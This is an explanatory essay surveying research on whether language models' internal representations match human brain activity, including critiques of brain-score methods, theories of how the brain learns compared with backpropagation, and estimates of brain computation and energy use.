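People need thousands of times less language than models do, so the two probably learn in different ways. But when a person and a language model take in the same text, the model's internal activity predicts some of the person's brain activity. Many neuroscientists have taken this as a sign that brains and language models process language similarly. *Brain–Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) considers 25 brain-imaging studies in light of a stronger claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that models converge on one representation of the real world as they grow and improve. If brains share that representation, deep learning models may already reproduce much of what the brain does, and the differences in how they learn may matter less than sceptics think.

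### How researchers compute a brain score

Most of these comparisons use an encoding model, a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a network's internal activity. Researchers build one in five steps:

1. People read or listen to a text while a machine records their brain activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels, often with one image every second or two. Electrocorticography is much faster, but it needs electrodes on the surface of the brain, so the participants are usually epilepsy patients who have them for medical reasons.
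2. The researchers give the same text to a language model and save the list of numbers that one of its layers produces for each word or sentence.
3. For each voxel or electrode, a method called ridge regression finds the weights that best turn those numbers into the recorded activity.
4. The researchers use these weights to predict the activity for text that they kept out of the regression, and compare the predictions with the recordings.
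5. They divide the result by the noise ceiling, an estimate of how well a perfect model could do when the recordings themselves are noisy. The result is the brain score.

Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

Σₜ (yₜ − xₜ·w)² + λ · Σⱼ wⱼ²

where yₜ is the recorded activity for sentence t and xₜ is the model's list of numbers for it. The second term penalises large weights. It is needed because a layer of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 that features in many of these studies, gives 1,600 numbers per sentence, while one popular experiment has only 243 sentences. Without a penalty, the regression would overfit.

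Suppose the model has a single unit, whose activity x is −1, 0 and 1 for three sentences, while a voxel's activity y is −3, 0 and 3. If λ is 1, the best weight is Σxy/(Σx² + λ) = 6/3 = 2. For three new sentences, the unit's activity is again −1, 0 and 1, so the predictions are −2, 0 and 2, but the scanner records 0, −3 and 3. The correlation between predictions and recordings is 0.5, and with a noise ceiling of 0.8 the brain score is 0.5/0.8, or about 63%.

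Other researchers report the share of variance that the model explains. They square both numbers, so the same result becomes 0.25/0.64, or 39%. Dividing by the ceiling can make a small effect look large. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) used a ceiling of 0.32, so the best model's score of 0.65 implies a raw correlation of about 0.21, or about 4% of the variance in the recordings.

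### The case for convergence

The modern version of this work began with vision. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues showed thousands of pictures of objects to two macaque monkeys and recorded from electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. A network optimised only to recognise objects could predict almost half of the explainable variance in the recordings, about twice as much as earlier models. Networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to be better at predicting the recordings, although nobody had designed them to predict brain activity.

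Martin Schrimpf and colleagues extended the approach to language in 2021. They tested 43 models on three existing datasets, two from fMRI and one from electrodes, each with 5 to 15 participants. GPT-2 XL did best and accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset. Models that predicted the next word better had higher brain scores, which the researchers took as evidence that the brain may be optimised for next-word prediction too. Untrained transformers also did surprisingly well, so some people inferred that the transformer design is itself brain-like.

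Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded brain activity through electrodes in nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a half-hour podcast. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), they argued that brains and models both predict the next word before it arrives, compare the prediction with the actual word, and represent words according to their context. The same year, Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King compared many transformers with brain recordings of 102 people reading sentences. The recordings came from fMRI and magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. Models that predicted words from context better also matched the brain better, but Caucheteux and King called the convergence only partial.

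More recent work by Goldstein and others, described in British Friends of the Hebrew University's *How Your Brain Understands Language May Be More Like AI*, found that later brain responses to a word matched deeper layers of a model. In June 2026 a team at Massachusetts General Hospital published recordings from single neurons. Some of these neurons carried information about a word up to a second before the person said it. According to Mass General Research Institute's *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech* (2026), the team found that these neurons and large language models process language in similar ways.

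### Predicting the brain without any language

The best-known brain scores came from a test with a serious flaw. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf's team had used. In the main one, people lay in a scanner and read short passages of three or four sentences. The earlier studies had shuffled all the sentences before choosing which to hold out, so the second sentence of a passage might be in the test data while the first and third were in the training data.

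fMRI signals change slowly, so recordings taken a few seconds apart look alike whatever the person is reading. To measure how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model with no information about language. It registered only which passage a recording came from and which recordings were close together in time. On the shuffled tests it beat GPT-2 XL, and it accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. In a dataset of people listening to stories, it explained over 100 times as much variance as GPT-2 XL.

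The fair way to run the test is to hold out whole passages. When Feghhi and colleagues did this, GPT-2 XL could no longer predict the story recordings better than chance. It still predicted the passage recordings, but much simpler information did nearly as well:

| What the regression used | Variance explained, experiment 1 | Variance explained, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each sentence and its position in the passage | 1.34% | 3.14% |
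| The same, plus a fixed meaning for each word | 2.48% | 3.95% |
| GPT-2 XL alone | 3.15% | 3.71% |
| All of these, plus word senses and grammar | 3.19% | 4.49% |

These percentages are not divided by a noise ceiling, so we can't compare them directly with the well-known 100% figure. The important result is that GPT-2 XL adds so little. A fixed meaning uses the same list of numbers for "mouse" in a sentence about computers and in one about cats, so the second row involves almost none of the context processing that makes transformers interesting.

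The reanalysis also explained the success of untrained networks. Sentence length and position accounted for at least 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict about brain activity. Its random layers shift the numbers for each token slightly upwards on average. The researchers summed these numbers over all the tokens in a sentence, so longer sentences got larger totals. The network also labels each token with its position in the text. A transformer with random weights therefore encodes both sentence length and position, so its success on this test is not evidence that its design resembles the brain's.

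In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026), the same group tested a wider range of models on the three datasets. When whole passages or stories were held out, models that predicted the next word better did not reliably have higher brain scores. This removes much of the support for Schrimpf's conclusion about what the brain is optimised for. The group also identified eight studies that had used shuffled tests, but this was clearly stated in only one of them.

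These criticisms do not show that the similarity is an illusion. Hadidi and colleagues titled their 2025 preprint *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, but the version published in *Nature Communications* is milder. In it, they write that "some apparent alignment" came from poor methods and that many studies avoid these pitfalls. Their criticism does not necessarily apply to Goldstein's podcast recordings or to the 102 readers. Feghhi and colleagues did not analyse datasets with many hours of recordings from each person, and they say the gap between simple and complex features may be larger in such datasets.

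### What survives stricter controls

Defenders of brain scores have tried to show that the match between models and brain activity depends on language. Parra compared 19 language models with three transformers of similar design trained on proteins instead of text. The match disappeared in the protein models, so it can't come from the transformer design or from the large number of model values available to fit the brain data. The result doesn't show how much of the match comes from fixed word meanings, which the protein models also lack.

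Parra also deleted the position labels that give the models information about word order, and brain scores fell by up to 0.4. This suggests that sentence structure matters, but for the models that predict the next word, scores may have fallen partly because the deletion also removed information about sentence length. Parra averaged those models' numbers for all the words in a sentence, and an average of position labels reveals how long the sentence is. The recordings came from the second experiment in the table, where sentence length was especially useful.

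Better evidence comes from differences between the two halves of the brain. Most people rely mainly on the left hemisphere for language, yet early maps of brain scores were surprisingly symmetrical. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* (2026) reports that an asymmetry emerges as models acquire formal linguistic competence, which is command of a language's rules and patterns. If brain scores reflected only sentence length, we would not expect them to change in this way as a model's grammar improved.

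*What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino, 2026) used existing brain scans of seven Japanese speakers in conversation. It held out whole scanning sessions for testing, which avoids the flaw in the shuffled tests. Brain activity matched the middle layers of a Llama model most closely, and the match improved when the model was given more of the preceding conversation, an improvement that fixed word meanings alone would not produce.

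The strictest test so far gave a wholly negative result. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set four requirements:

- The model's activity must predict recordings better than scrambled versions of itself, such as the same activity shifted in time.
- It must resemble the various parts of the brain in the same pattern as another brain does.
- Removing one kind of information from it must harm the predictions only where that information should matter.
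- It must come reasonably close to the agreement between brain recordings.

None of the 146 combinations of model and data that Jia judged met any of these requirements.

This is weaker evidence about language models than it seems. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons in the prediction test had a positive correlation even before Jia applied any controls, so most of the predictions were already of no use. In one of the three main datasets, even comparisons between different people's brain activity failed the second requirement. Only an artificial signal that Jia had planted in simulated data met all four requirements. Jia accepts that the result doesn't settle whether language models can ever align with brains. It does show that many results would have looked positive under looser rules, including 1,224 of the 2,304 comparisons of patterns across the brain.

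### Is prediction the reason for the match?

Even if language models match the brain to some extent, the reason may not be that both predict words. There is independent evidence that people predict. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth cite many studies that found distinctive electrical responses to words that don't fit or that nobody would expect. But they doubt that prediction explains the brain scores, because the layers of a language model closest to the output are the best at predicting the next word, while the middle layers are the best at predicting the brain. They suggest instead that a model has to discover many useful features of language to predict text, and that the brain uses some of the same features for its own purposes.

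Changes in brain scores during training support the same conclusion. *From Language to Cognition* (2025), by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, followed eight models through their training and measured brain scores with stricter tests than Schrimpf's. Brain scores rose as prediction improved for roughly the first 2 billion tokens. Over the rest of training, up to about 300 billion tokens, prediction kept improving, but its link with brain scores weakened. Larger models also did not reliably match the brain better once the researchers allowed for their longer lists of numbers. These results count against the view that models become steadily more brain-like as developers scale them up.

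*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of the model-brain similarity across languages, using fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The models were mostly versions of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. Their activity predicted activity in a broad and similar set of brain regions in all three languages, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one dataset.

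But the model's processing of context did not consistently improve the predictions over fixed word meanings. The brain scores of the different layers also did not follow surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word was. Yang and colleagues conclude that brain scores mostly reflect information about words that the model preserves from layer to layer. Unlike their study, the dialogue study found an advantage for longer context and a strong link between brain scores and how many independent ways a layer's numbers vary. The two studies used different models, languages and tasks, so both could be right about their own data.

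A 2026 study in *Nature Neuroscience* suggests that people don't put equal effort into predicting every word. ESI (2026), a neuroscience institute in Frankfurt that took part in the research, reports that people's predictions are more accurate within a constituent, such as a phrase, than across the boundary between two constituents. Nai Ding of Zhejiang University, who co-authored the study, explains in IBM's *Why the human brain may hold the key to cheaper, smarter AI* that the brain compresses the words into a single unit of meaning at the end of a phrase or sentence. This takes effort, so the brain puts less into predicting the next word.

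The first word of a phrase is harder for any system to predict, because more words could come next. Randy Harris, a professor of rhetoric, gave IBM roughly this explanation, saying that people are "more open" about what comes next once a phrase has ended. Ding makes the more interesting claim that the brain predicts these words less well than it could. If so, the brain's objective differs from a language model's, whose training counts the error on every token equally. The brain would be giving up some accuracy so that it has a shorter summary to hold in its limited working memory.

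### Making a model less like the brain

Correlations can't show whether resembling the brain helps a model. Merlin and Toneva (2026) therefore deliberately reduced the resemblance in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*. They fine-tuned versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama on stories that volunteers had read in an fMRI scanner. They added a small component to predict the volunteers' brain activity from the model's activity, and trained the model to make those predictions fail while continuing to train it on ordinary text prediction. For comparison, they trained a second set of models in the same way but with the brain images in scrambled order, which left the resemblance intact.

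They compared only pairs of models that predicted text equally well. On more than 200 language tests, the models trained to resemble the brain less did significantly worse overall, especially in tests of meaning and grammar. A third set, trained to resemble the brain more, did better than the others. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed statistical significance with one set of stories. It was inconsistent with the other set, where training had removed less of the resemblance.

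Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. A simpler explanation is that brain activity during reading reflects the meaning and grammar of the text, so a model that erases whatever predicts the brain will also erase some of its information about meaning and grammar. The scrambled images can't rule this out, because they contain no usable information about the text for training to erase. The language tests also work by training a simple classifier on the model's activity, which shows whether the information can still be read from it. A better comparison would erase an equal amount of linguistic information chosen without using brain data. If that did less damage, it would suggest that brains are a good guide to what a language model needs.

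### From representation to computation to learning

The argument from brain scores to human-like intelligence depends on two unreliable inferences, first from shared representations to shared computation, and then from shared computation to a shared way of learning.

Two systems share a representation if they arrange information so that the same things are close together in both. They may compute that arrangement in different ways. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025) compared the brain activity of people looking at photographs with the activity of a language model reading captions of the same photographs. The two matched well in visual areas of the brain, and whole captions matched better than the same words taken separately. The people started from light and the model from text, so the operations that produced the similar representations must have been very different,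 at least in the early stages.

To establish that language models and the brain share computation, researchers would also have to show that the intermediate steps match. In vision, they already knew the rough order in which brain areas process an image and could compare it with the order of a network's layers. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that nobody understands the stages of language processing well enough to do this, so there is no agreed standard for a successful match. Goldstein's finding that deeper layers match later brain responses is some evidence of a shared order. Yang and colleagues found little sign of such an order in space, since the brain regions that BERT predicted hardly changed from layer to layer. But their scanner took one image every two seconds, too slowly to detect an order that unfolds within a fraction of a second.

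Even in vision, the match looks weaker under closer inspection. Each visual area resembles the other areas to differing degrees, in a pattern that is very stable from person to person. A model that worked like one of these areas should reproduce its pattern, but *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that even top-ranked models often fail to. It argues that a model can be a useful tool for studying the brain without explaining how the brain computes. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* defends a similar use, in which scientists experiment on language models much as they do on mice.

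Even in the simplest cases, two systems can compute the same thing without having learned it the same way. In the earlier example with two weights, alternating practice on the two tasks gradually leads to weights of (0, 1), while solving two equations gives the same weights at once. The finished models are identical, so no test of them could reveal which method produced them. Similarly, in the experiment with rings of images, people and small transformers learned to apply the same rule in similar ways, although the transformers trained on thousands of times as many examples.

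Encoding studies seldom examine learning. The participants read a language they have known since childhood, and the model's weights are fixed, so researchers compare the two after both have finished learning. The study most relevant to the data gap is by Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that a model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, already predicted brain responses well. However, Feghhi and colleagues list it among the studies that used shuffled tests. If the result holds up, a modest amount of text is enough for a high brain score. But models trained on that much text still do worse than people on grammar tests, so a high score would not mean that they had learned as much as a child.

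### Language and reasoning in the brain

Most of the strongest matches come from the brain's language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mainly on the left. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, and her colleagues have found that this network responds strongly when people read, listen or speak, whatever the topic, but responds little when they do arithmetic, solve puzzles or hold a list of locations in mind. Those tasks instead activate the multiple demand network, a separate set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that becomes more active as problems get harder. Reading computer code also relies mostly on this second network.

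Brain damage provides stronger evidence, because it shows which areas a person can do without. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men whose strokes or injuries had destroyed most of their grammar. They could no longer tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man", but they could still tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and work out sums with brackets. Other people with severe language loss can play chess or reason about causes. These cases show that most of an adult's reasoning happens outside the language network. They don't show that a person could learn to reason without language, because these patients had learned it before their injuries.

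*From Language to Cognition* concludes that the language network mainly encodes the formal structure of language, which may explain why brain scores stop tracking a model's progress. A model learns most of that structure early in training. Much of what it learns later, such as facts, arithmetic and ways of solving problems, has no counterpart in the language network, so learning it need not raise the model's brain score. A model that reasons well could therefore score about the same on this network as one that only writes fluent but meaningless text.

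Models also predict activity outside the language network. Yang's team found matches in regions that follow the events of a story, and the dialogue study found them in areas that control speech. But following a story in a scanner places few demands on reasoning. To compare how people and models reason, researchers would need to record the multiple demand network while people work on unfamiliar problems, and record the activity of models working on the same problems. They would also need to test the regression on problems that weren't used to fit it, and check that each problem's difficulty, or the time people spent on it, could not predict the brain recordings equally well.

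## How do brains learn and compute differently, and does the difference matter?

Developers know how a language model learns because they wrote the rule that updates its weights. Neuroscientists have several competing theories about how the brain learns, supported mostly by simulations.

### What backpropagation requires

Gradient descent relies on backpropagation to work out which way to move each weight. This algorithm starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers. Take a chain in which an input x is multiplied by a weight w₁ to give the activity h of a hidden unit, and h is multiplied by w₂ to give the output. If e is the target minus the output, the two updates are

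Δw₂ = η · e · h

Δw₁ = η · e · w₂ · x

where η is the step size. The update for w₁ depends on w₂, the strength of a connection further along the chain. A computer can look this number up, but a synapse has no obvious way of finding out how strong another synapse is. Signals also cross most synapses in one direction only, so the error would need a separate route back with matching strengths.

*The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired methods, adds that backpropagation separates training from use, which brains probably don't do. It also says that backpropagation is still the best way to train artificial networks.

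In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that the return route doesn't need matching strengths. They replaced w₂ in the second update with a fixed random number b. Suppose the input and target are both 1 and both weights start at 0.5. Backpropagation raises both weights to 1. If b is −0.8, w₁ moves the wrong way at first and the output gets worse. But once w₁ turns negative, so does h, which pushes w₂ below zero. The weights settle near −1.46 and −0.68, which multiply to give the correct output of 1. The method worked on small problems, but in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, including Lillicrap, found that it and several related methods did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet.

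In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues proposed that the cortex's many feedback connections slightly change the activity of earlier neurons. Each synapse could then learn from the difference between its neuron's activity with and without the feedback, using only local information. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026) defends a similar idea, in which the error signal is a change in activity over time, and claims that no other account fits the evidence as well.

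*'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) proposes that separate neurons carry the errors instead. In people, monkeys, mice and birds, researchers have recorded responses to mismatches between expected and actual events, and many of the cells involved lie in the cortex's upper layers. Max and colleagues simulated a network of error neurons and ordinary neurons, with connections based on the macaque visual cortex. The network closely approximated backpropagation and could learn across many simulated brain areas, while rival models that compute errors inside the ordinary neurons failed with more than two. This shows that such a circuit could work, but experimenters have not yet tested the model's predictions in animals.

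### Changing activity before weights

Predictive coding is a theory in which neurons constantly predict one another's activity and adjust to reduce the errors. Its learning rule can closely match backpropagation if the neurons' activity barely changes before the weights do. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) argues that in the brain, the activity changes fully first. The paper calls this prospective configuration, because the neurons move to the activity they should have after learning, and the weights then change to make it permanent.

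In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. It smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose one hidden neuron links the sight of the river to both expectations, and every connection has a weight of 1. Backpropagation weakens the connection from the river to the hidden neuron, so the bear's expectation of smelling salmon also weakens.

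With prospective configuration, the hidden neuron's activity h first settles where it minimises

E = ½(h − 1)² + ½(0 − h)² + ½(1 − h)²

The three terms are the mismatches with the sight of the river, the missing sound and the smell. The minimum is at h = 2/3. At that level the hidden neuron's prediction for the salmon smell would be too low, so learning strengthens the connection to that smell. The table shows the result of one update. The step sizes are 0.2 for backpropagation and 0.5 for prospective configuration, so that both reduce the expectation of water by about the same amount.

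| | Expectation of water | Expectation of salmon |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| What the bear found | 0 | 1 |
| After backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After prospective configuration | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Song and colleagues found similar benefits in small networks that classified pictures of clothing. Prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation when the network updated its weights after every example, as an animal must. It also forgot less when training alternated between two sets of five kinds of clothing, and did better on small colour photographs and three simple reinforcement learning tasks. Developers normally average over a batch of examples before each update, which helps backpropagation much more, so testing under the conditions of animal learning puts backpropagation at a disadvantage.

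They also compared the two rules with human behaviour. In an earlier experiment, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. Later they sometimes felt the "blue" force against a red background. Afterwards, their corrections on blue trials had changed too, as if they had inferred from the force that they were in the blue situation. A small network reproduced this with prospective configuration but not with backpropagation, because backpropagation does not change the weights leading from an inactive unit.

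That is suggestive, but a larger network trained with backpropagation might learn to use feedback to infer the situation through its activity alone, as language models do in their context windows. Letting the activity settle also takes extra computing. Song and colleagues cite a newer version that is about as fast as backpropagation, and suggest that special analogue hardware could make it faster still.

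### Teaching signals in mice

The most direct evidence about the brain's learning rule comes from a preprint by Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. The preprint compares three possibilities: the network computes errors without using dendrites (the branches on which neurons receive most of their input), the dendrites all receive the same error signal, or each neuron receives a signal suited to its own effect on the outcome, as backpropagation requires.

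This is usually impossible to test because nobody knows what effect a given neuron has on behaviour. The researchers avoided this problem by deciding the effects themselves. As MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in March 2026, they connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's brain to a visual display. To earn a sugary reward, the mouse had to make some of the neurons more active and others less active. The mice learned to do this within a week.

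As the mice learned, the two groups of neurons received opposite error signals at their dendrites. When the researchers suppressed these signals, the mice failed to learn. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (Scheib, Newman and colleagues, 2026) also found that dendrites and cell bodies carry different information while mice learn and correct movements, which fits the idea that dendrites receive their own signals.

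The MIT result is strong evidence against the view that the cortex learns only from signals broadcast to many neurons at once, such as dopamine. It doesn't show which of the more precise theories is right, since backpropagation, its approximations and prospective configuration all need signals specific to each neuron. The chosen neurons controlled the display directly, so we still don't know how the brain corrects a neuron many steps away from the outcome.

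If the brain approximates backpropagation, its learning rule probably doesn't explain why people need less data than models. If it uses a better rule, developers could try that rule in software. Nobody appears to have shown that any of these alternatives beats backpropagation in a large language model.

### How much computing does a brain do?

The brain might also learn from less data because it does more computing. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered several ways to estimate the computing needed to match a brain. His preferred method counts signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If each signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a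 second.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, so at that rate a brain performs

10¹⁵ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²⁴ operations by age 30.

The largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶.

| Operations a second | Total by age 30 | Compared with the training run |
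|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 10²² | 50,000 times less |
| 10¹⁵ (probably enough) | 10²⁴ | 500 times less |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of his range) | 10²⁶ | 5 times less |
| 10²¹ (less than a 10% chance that more is needed) | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times more |

Estimates of the computation needed to match the brain vary widely because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. Those that scale up from the retina run from 10¹² to 10²⁰ operations a second, depending on which model of the retina they use. Scaling up one deep network built to imitate a single neuron would give about 10²¹ for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and many do similar work, so a simpler system might perform the same tasks.

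Carlsmith also warns against calling any of these figures the brain's "equivalent". We can ask how many bricks would be enough to replace a steel bridge with a brick one, but asking how many bricks the steel is equivalent to has no clear meaning. A number of bricks that is enough also isn't necessarily the smallest number that would do.

If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, frontier models have already used far more computation in total than a person, so a lack of total computation can't explain why they need so much data. But the brain uses more computation per word. By age 18, it would have performed about 6 × 10²³ operations, or 3 × 10¹⁵ for each of the 210 million words in Patel's estimate. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and used about 2.4 × 10¹² operations per training token, roughly a thousand times less. This comparison overstates the computation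 the brain uses for language, because much of its work goes into seeing and moving. Still, part of the human advantage may come from processing a small amount of data more thoroughly, much as the ensembles described earlier needed less text because they used more computation.

### Energy and synapses

The brain's energy use is easier to measure. Twenty watts for 30 years comes to

20 × 24 × 365 × 30 ≈ 5.3 million watt-hours, or about 5 MWh.

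Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million GPU hours on chips rated at 700 watts each. At full power, that is about 21,600 MWh without cooling, or 4,100 times the brain's total. The brain's total includes the energy for all its daily work as well as learning, but the Llama figure leaves out the energy used to run the model after training.

The difference in energy use matters for a robot that runs on batteries, but much less for office work. A machine that used 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. High energy use could slow the construction of data centres without limiting what the software inside them can learn.

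Comparing synapses with weights is harder. Patel counts one synapse as one weight when guessing that models need only 20 times more weights to match the brain. But a synapse may do more than a weight, because its strength can change for a fraction of a second or for years, and its effect depends on its position on the dendrite. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated from the sizes of synapses in a rat's hippocampus that each could store about 4.7 bits, slightly more than the 2 to 4 bits a language model stores per weight.

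A model can also use one weight where the brain would need many synapses. A transformer uses the same weights for every token in its context window, and many image networks use the same weights to look for an edge anywhere in a picture. The brain can't reuse a synapse in another place, so it needs separate ones for different parts of the visual field. Comparing the number of weights with the number of synapses is therefore a poor way to judge whether a model has the brain's capacity to learn.

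### Innate learning signals

A language model has a single objective in pretraining, but a brain may have many. In 2016 the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, proposed that different brain areas learn from different error signals, and that these signals change as a person develops. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel recalls Marblestone's argument that these objectives were a more important product of evolution than the settings of the learning process.

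Steven Byrnes has worked out a similar view in detail. He divides the brain into a large part that learns almost from scratch, including the cortex, and a smaller part that evolution specified much more closely, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. The smaller part reacts to simple cues and sends the rewards and other signals that train the larger part.

Suppose a crude innate detector makes a child flinch when something small scuttles nearby. The cortex learns to predict the flinch from everything else the child knows. Later, the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to alarm the child, although no gene encodes the word "spider". The genome needs to specify only the detector and its connection to the learning system, which is consistent with the genome's small size.

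There is good evidence that babies' attention is selective from early on. They prefer faces, though what they innately prefer may be as simple as a dark T shape on a pale background. They also look longest at sequences that are neither too predictable nor too complicated. In an online study described by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 144 babies looked longer at new animated animals than at familiar ones, in a pattern that matched a mathematical model of rational exploration.

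The idea that such signals explain how people learn from so little data is still a conjecture. Vong and colleagues' network learned some words from one child's recordings without any of these signals, but it learned far less than the child did. A direct test would train two networks on the same recordings, one with added signals such as an interest in faces, and compare how much each learned. A large improvement would support Marblestone and Byrnes. If the improvement were small, the added signals might be the wrong ones, or the brain's advantage might come from something else.

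### Learning by watching, by acting, and choosing between them

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (March 2026), Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, who did the work at Meta, propose an architecture that would make learning signals like these part of an AI system. They divide learning into two kinds. System A learns from observation, as a baby does when it gets used to the sounds of its native language, and as a language model does in pretraining. System B learns from action, as a child does when learning to walk, and as models do in reinforcement learning.

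Learning from action and learning from observation could each make up for the other's weaknesses. Learning from action takes a huge number of attempts, but a system that can already predict the results of its actions can make some of those attempts in simulation first. Learning from observation depends on having good data, and a system that can act can collect it.

In current AI, engineers decide when a model learns in each way and what data it uses. Dupoux and colleagues would give these decisions to a controller called System M. It would monitor signals such as prediction errors, the appearance of a face or low energy, and switch the other systems between learning and acting. When a toddler gets a new toy, for example, System M might first direct her to watch another child and later to try the toy herself. During sleep, it would disconnect the senses and replay memories.

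The controller stays fixed during an agent's life, so something has to design it. They propose a process with two levels:

1. A set of numbers φ, which plays the part of a genome, specifies the controller and the starting state of Systems A and B.
2. The agent lives in a simulated environment, where Systems A and B learn under the controller's direction.
3. At the end of its life, a score for how well it did is used to improve φ for the next generation.

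Developers have built parts of this. DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict the course of a game, used those predictions to plan its moves, and reached superhuman performance in Go. Dreamer practises in simulations it has learned to generate. Other programs seek out surprising situations, or choose which past experiences to replay based on how large an error they made on each. But Dupoux and colleagues haven't built the full architecture or tested its controller. They call it a blueprint and think that fully autonomous learning with a broad scope is "probably decades away".

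The two-level process could also require an enormous amount of computation, because each simulated life provides only one score. Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions of these lives. If each took the 10²⁴ operations estimated for a person's first 30 years, a million would take 10³⁰, about 2,000 times as many as the largest training run in the earlier comparison. They suggest starting with simpler environments and more efficient learners. Developers might also avoid this computation by designing the controller themselves, or by training an existing model to make the same choices.

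Their description of current systems also seems too bleak. They say that models learn "essentially *nothing*" after release, and they treat methods for adapting models during use as minor variations on a rigid system. That is a fair description of the weights, but six months later GPT-6 Astra was learning unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people needed. A model can also choose what to try next in such a game without a separate controller. The proposal is more persuasive about learning that has to last and about settings such as homes, where robots can't rely on carefully prepared data.

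### Two inferences from the brain

The MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum called the human child "the only learning system in the known universe" that reliably grows into full human intelligence. Some people infer from this that the ways AI systems differ from the brain are defects.

The observation is a good reason to study children, but the inference holds only if human-like intelligence depends on the feature in question. One example can't show which features are essential. The human brain had to fit through the birth canal, run on 20 watts and develop from a small genome, and evolution could only modify existing designs. Some of the brain's features may therefore solve problems that engineers don't have.

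Other animals can help to separate the features essential to intelligence from the rest. Crows plan and use tools without a layered cortex like ours, so intelligence of that kind doesn't depend on one. Intelligent animals all seem to keep learning throughout their lives, which supports the idea that continual learning matters. But no animal can copy what it has learned directly into another's brain, so each one has to learn for itself. A company can train one model and copy it a million times, so each copy has less need to learn efficiently.

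The opposite inference is that machines can reach the same abilities by other means, as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. This inference also needs more support than an analogy. Aircraft and birds both depend on lift, and the Wright brothers succeeded partly because they measured the lift of different wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Nobody has an equally good theory of what makes learning efficient, so we can't be sure that engineers have kept the part of the brain's method that matters.

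The claim also has to specify an ability. Airliners are faster than any bird and carry far more weight, but they can't land on a branch or find their own fuel. Those limits don't matter for crossing an ocean, but they would for a machine that had to live in a forest. Similarly, a model might outperform people at programming and still be unable to learn a language from a child's experience.

For abilities that machines already have, the second inference is clearly right. Computers play chess better than any person without playing as people do, and Astra's results on new games show that some kinds of fast learning don't require a brain's learning rule either. But the brain is still the only system known to learn language from a few hundred million words, or to keep many new skills over years of work. Its success makes it a sensible place to look for ideas, though it doesn't show which parts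 engineers should copy.

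## How much can models achieve without learning as people do?

A company can afford to train a model very inefficiently if it can copy the trained model as often as it likes. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines someone who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, but a model can do that reading and then use the skill in billions of sessions.

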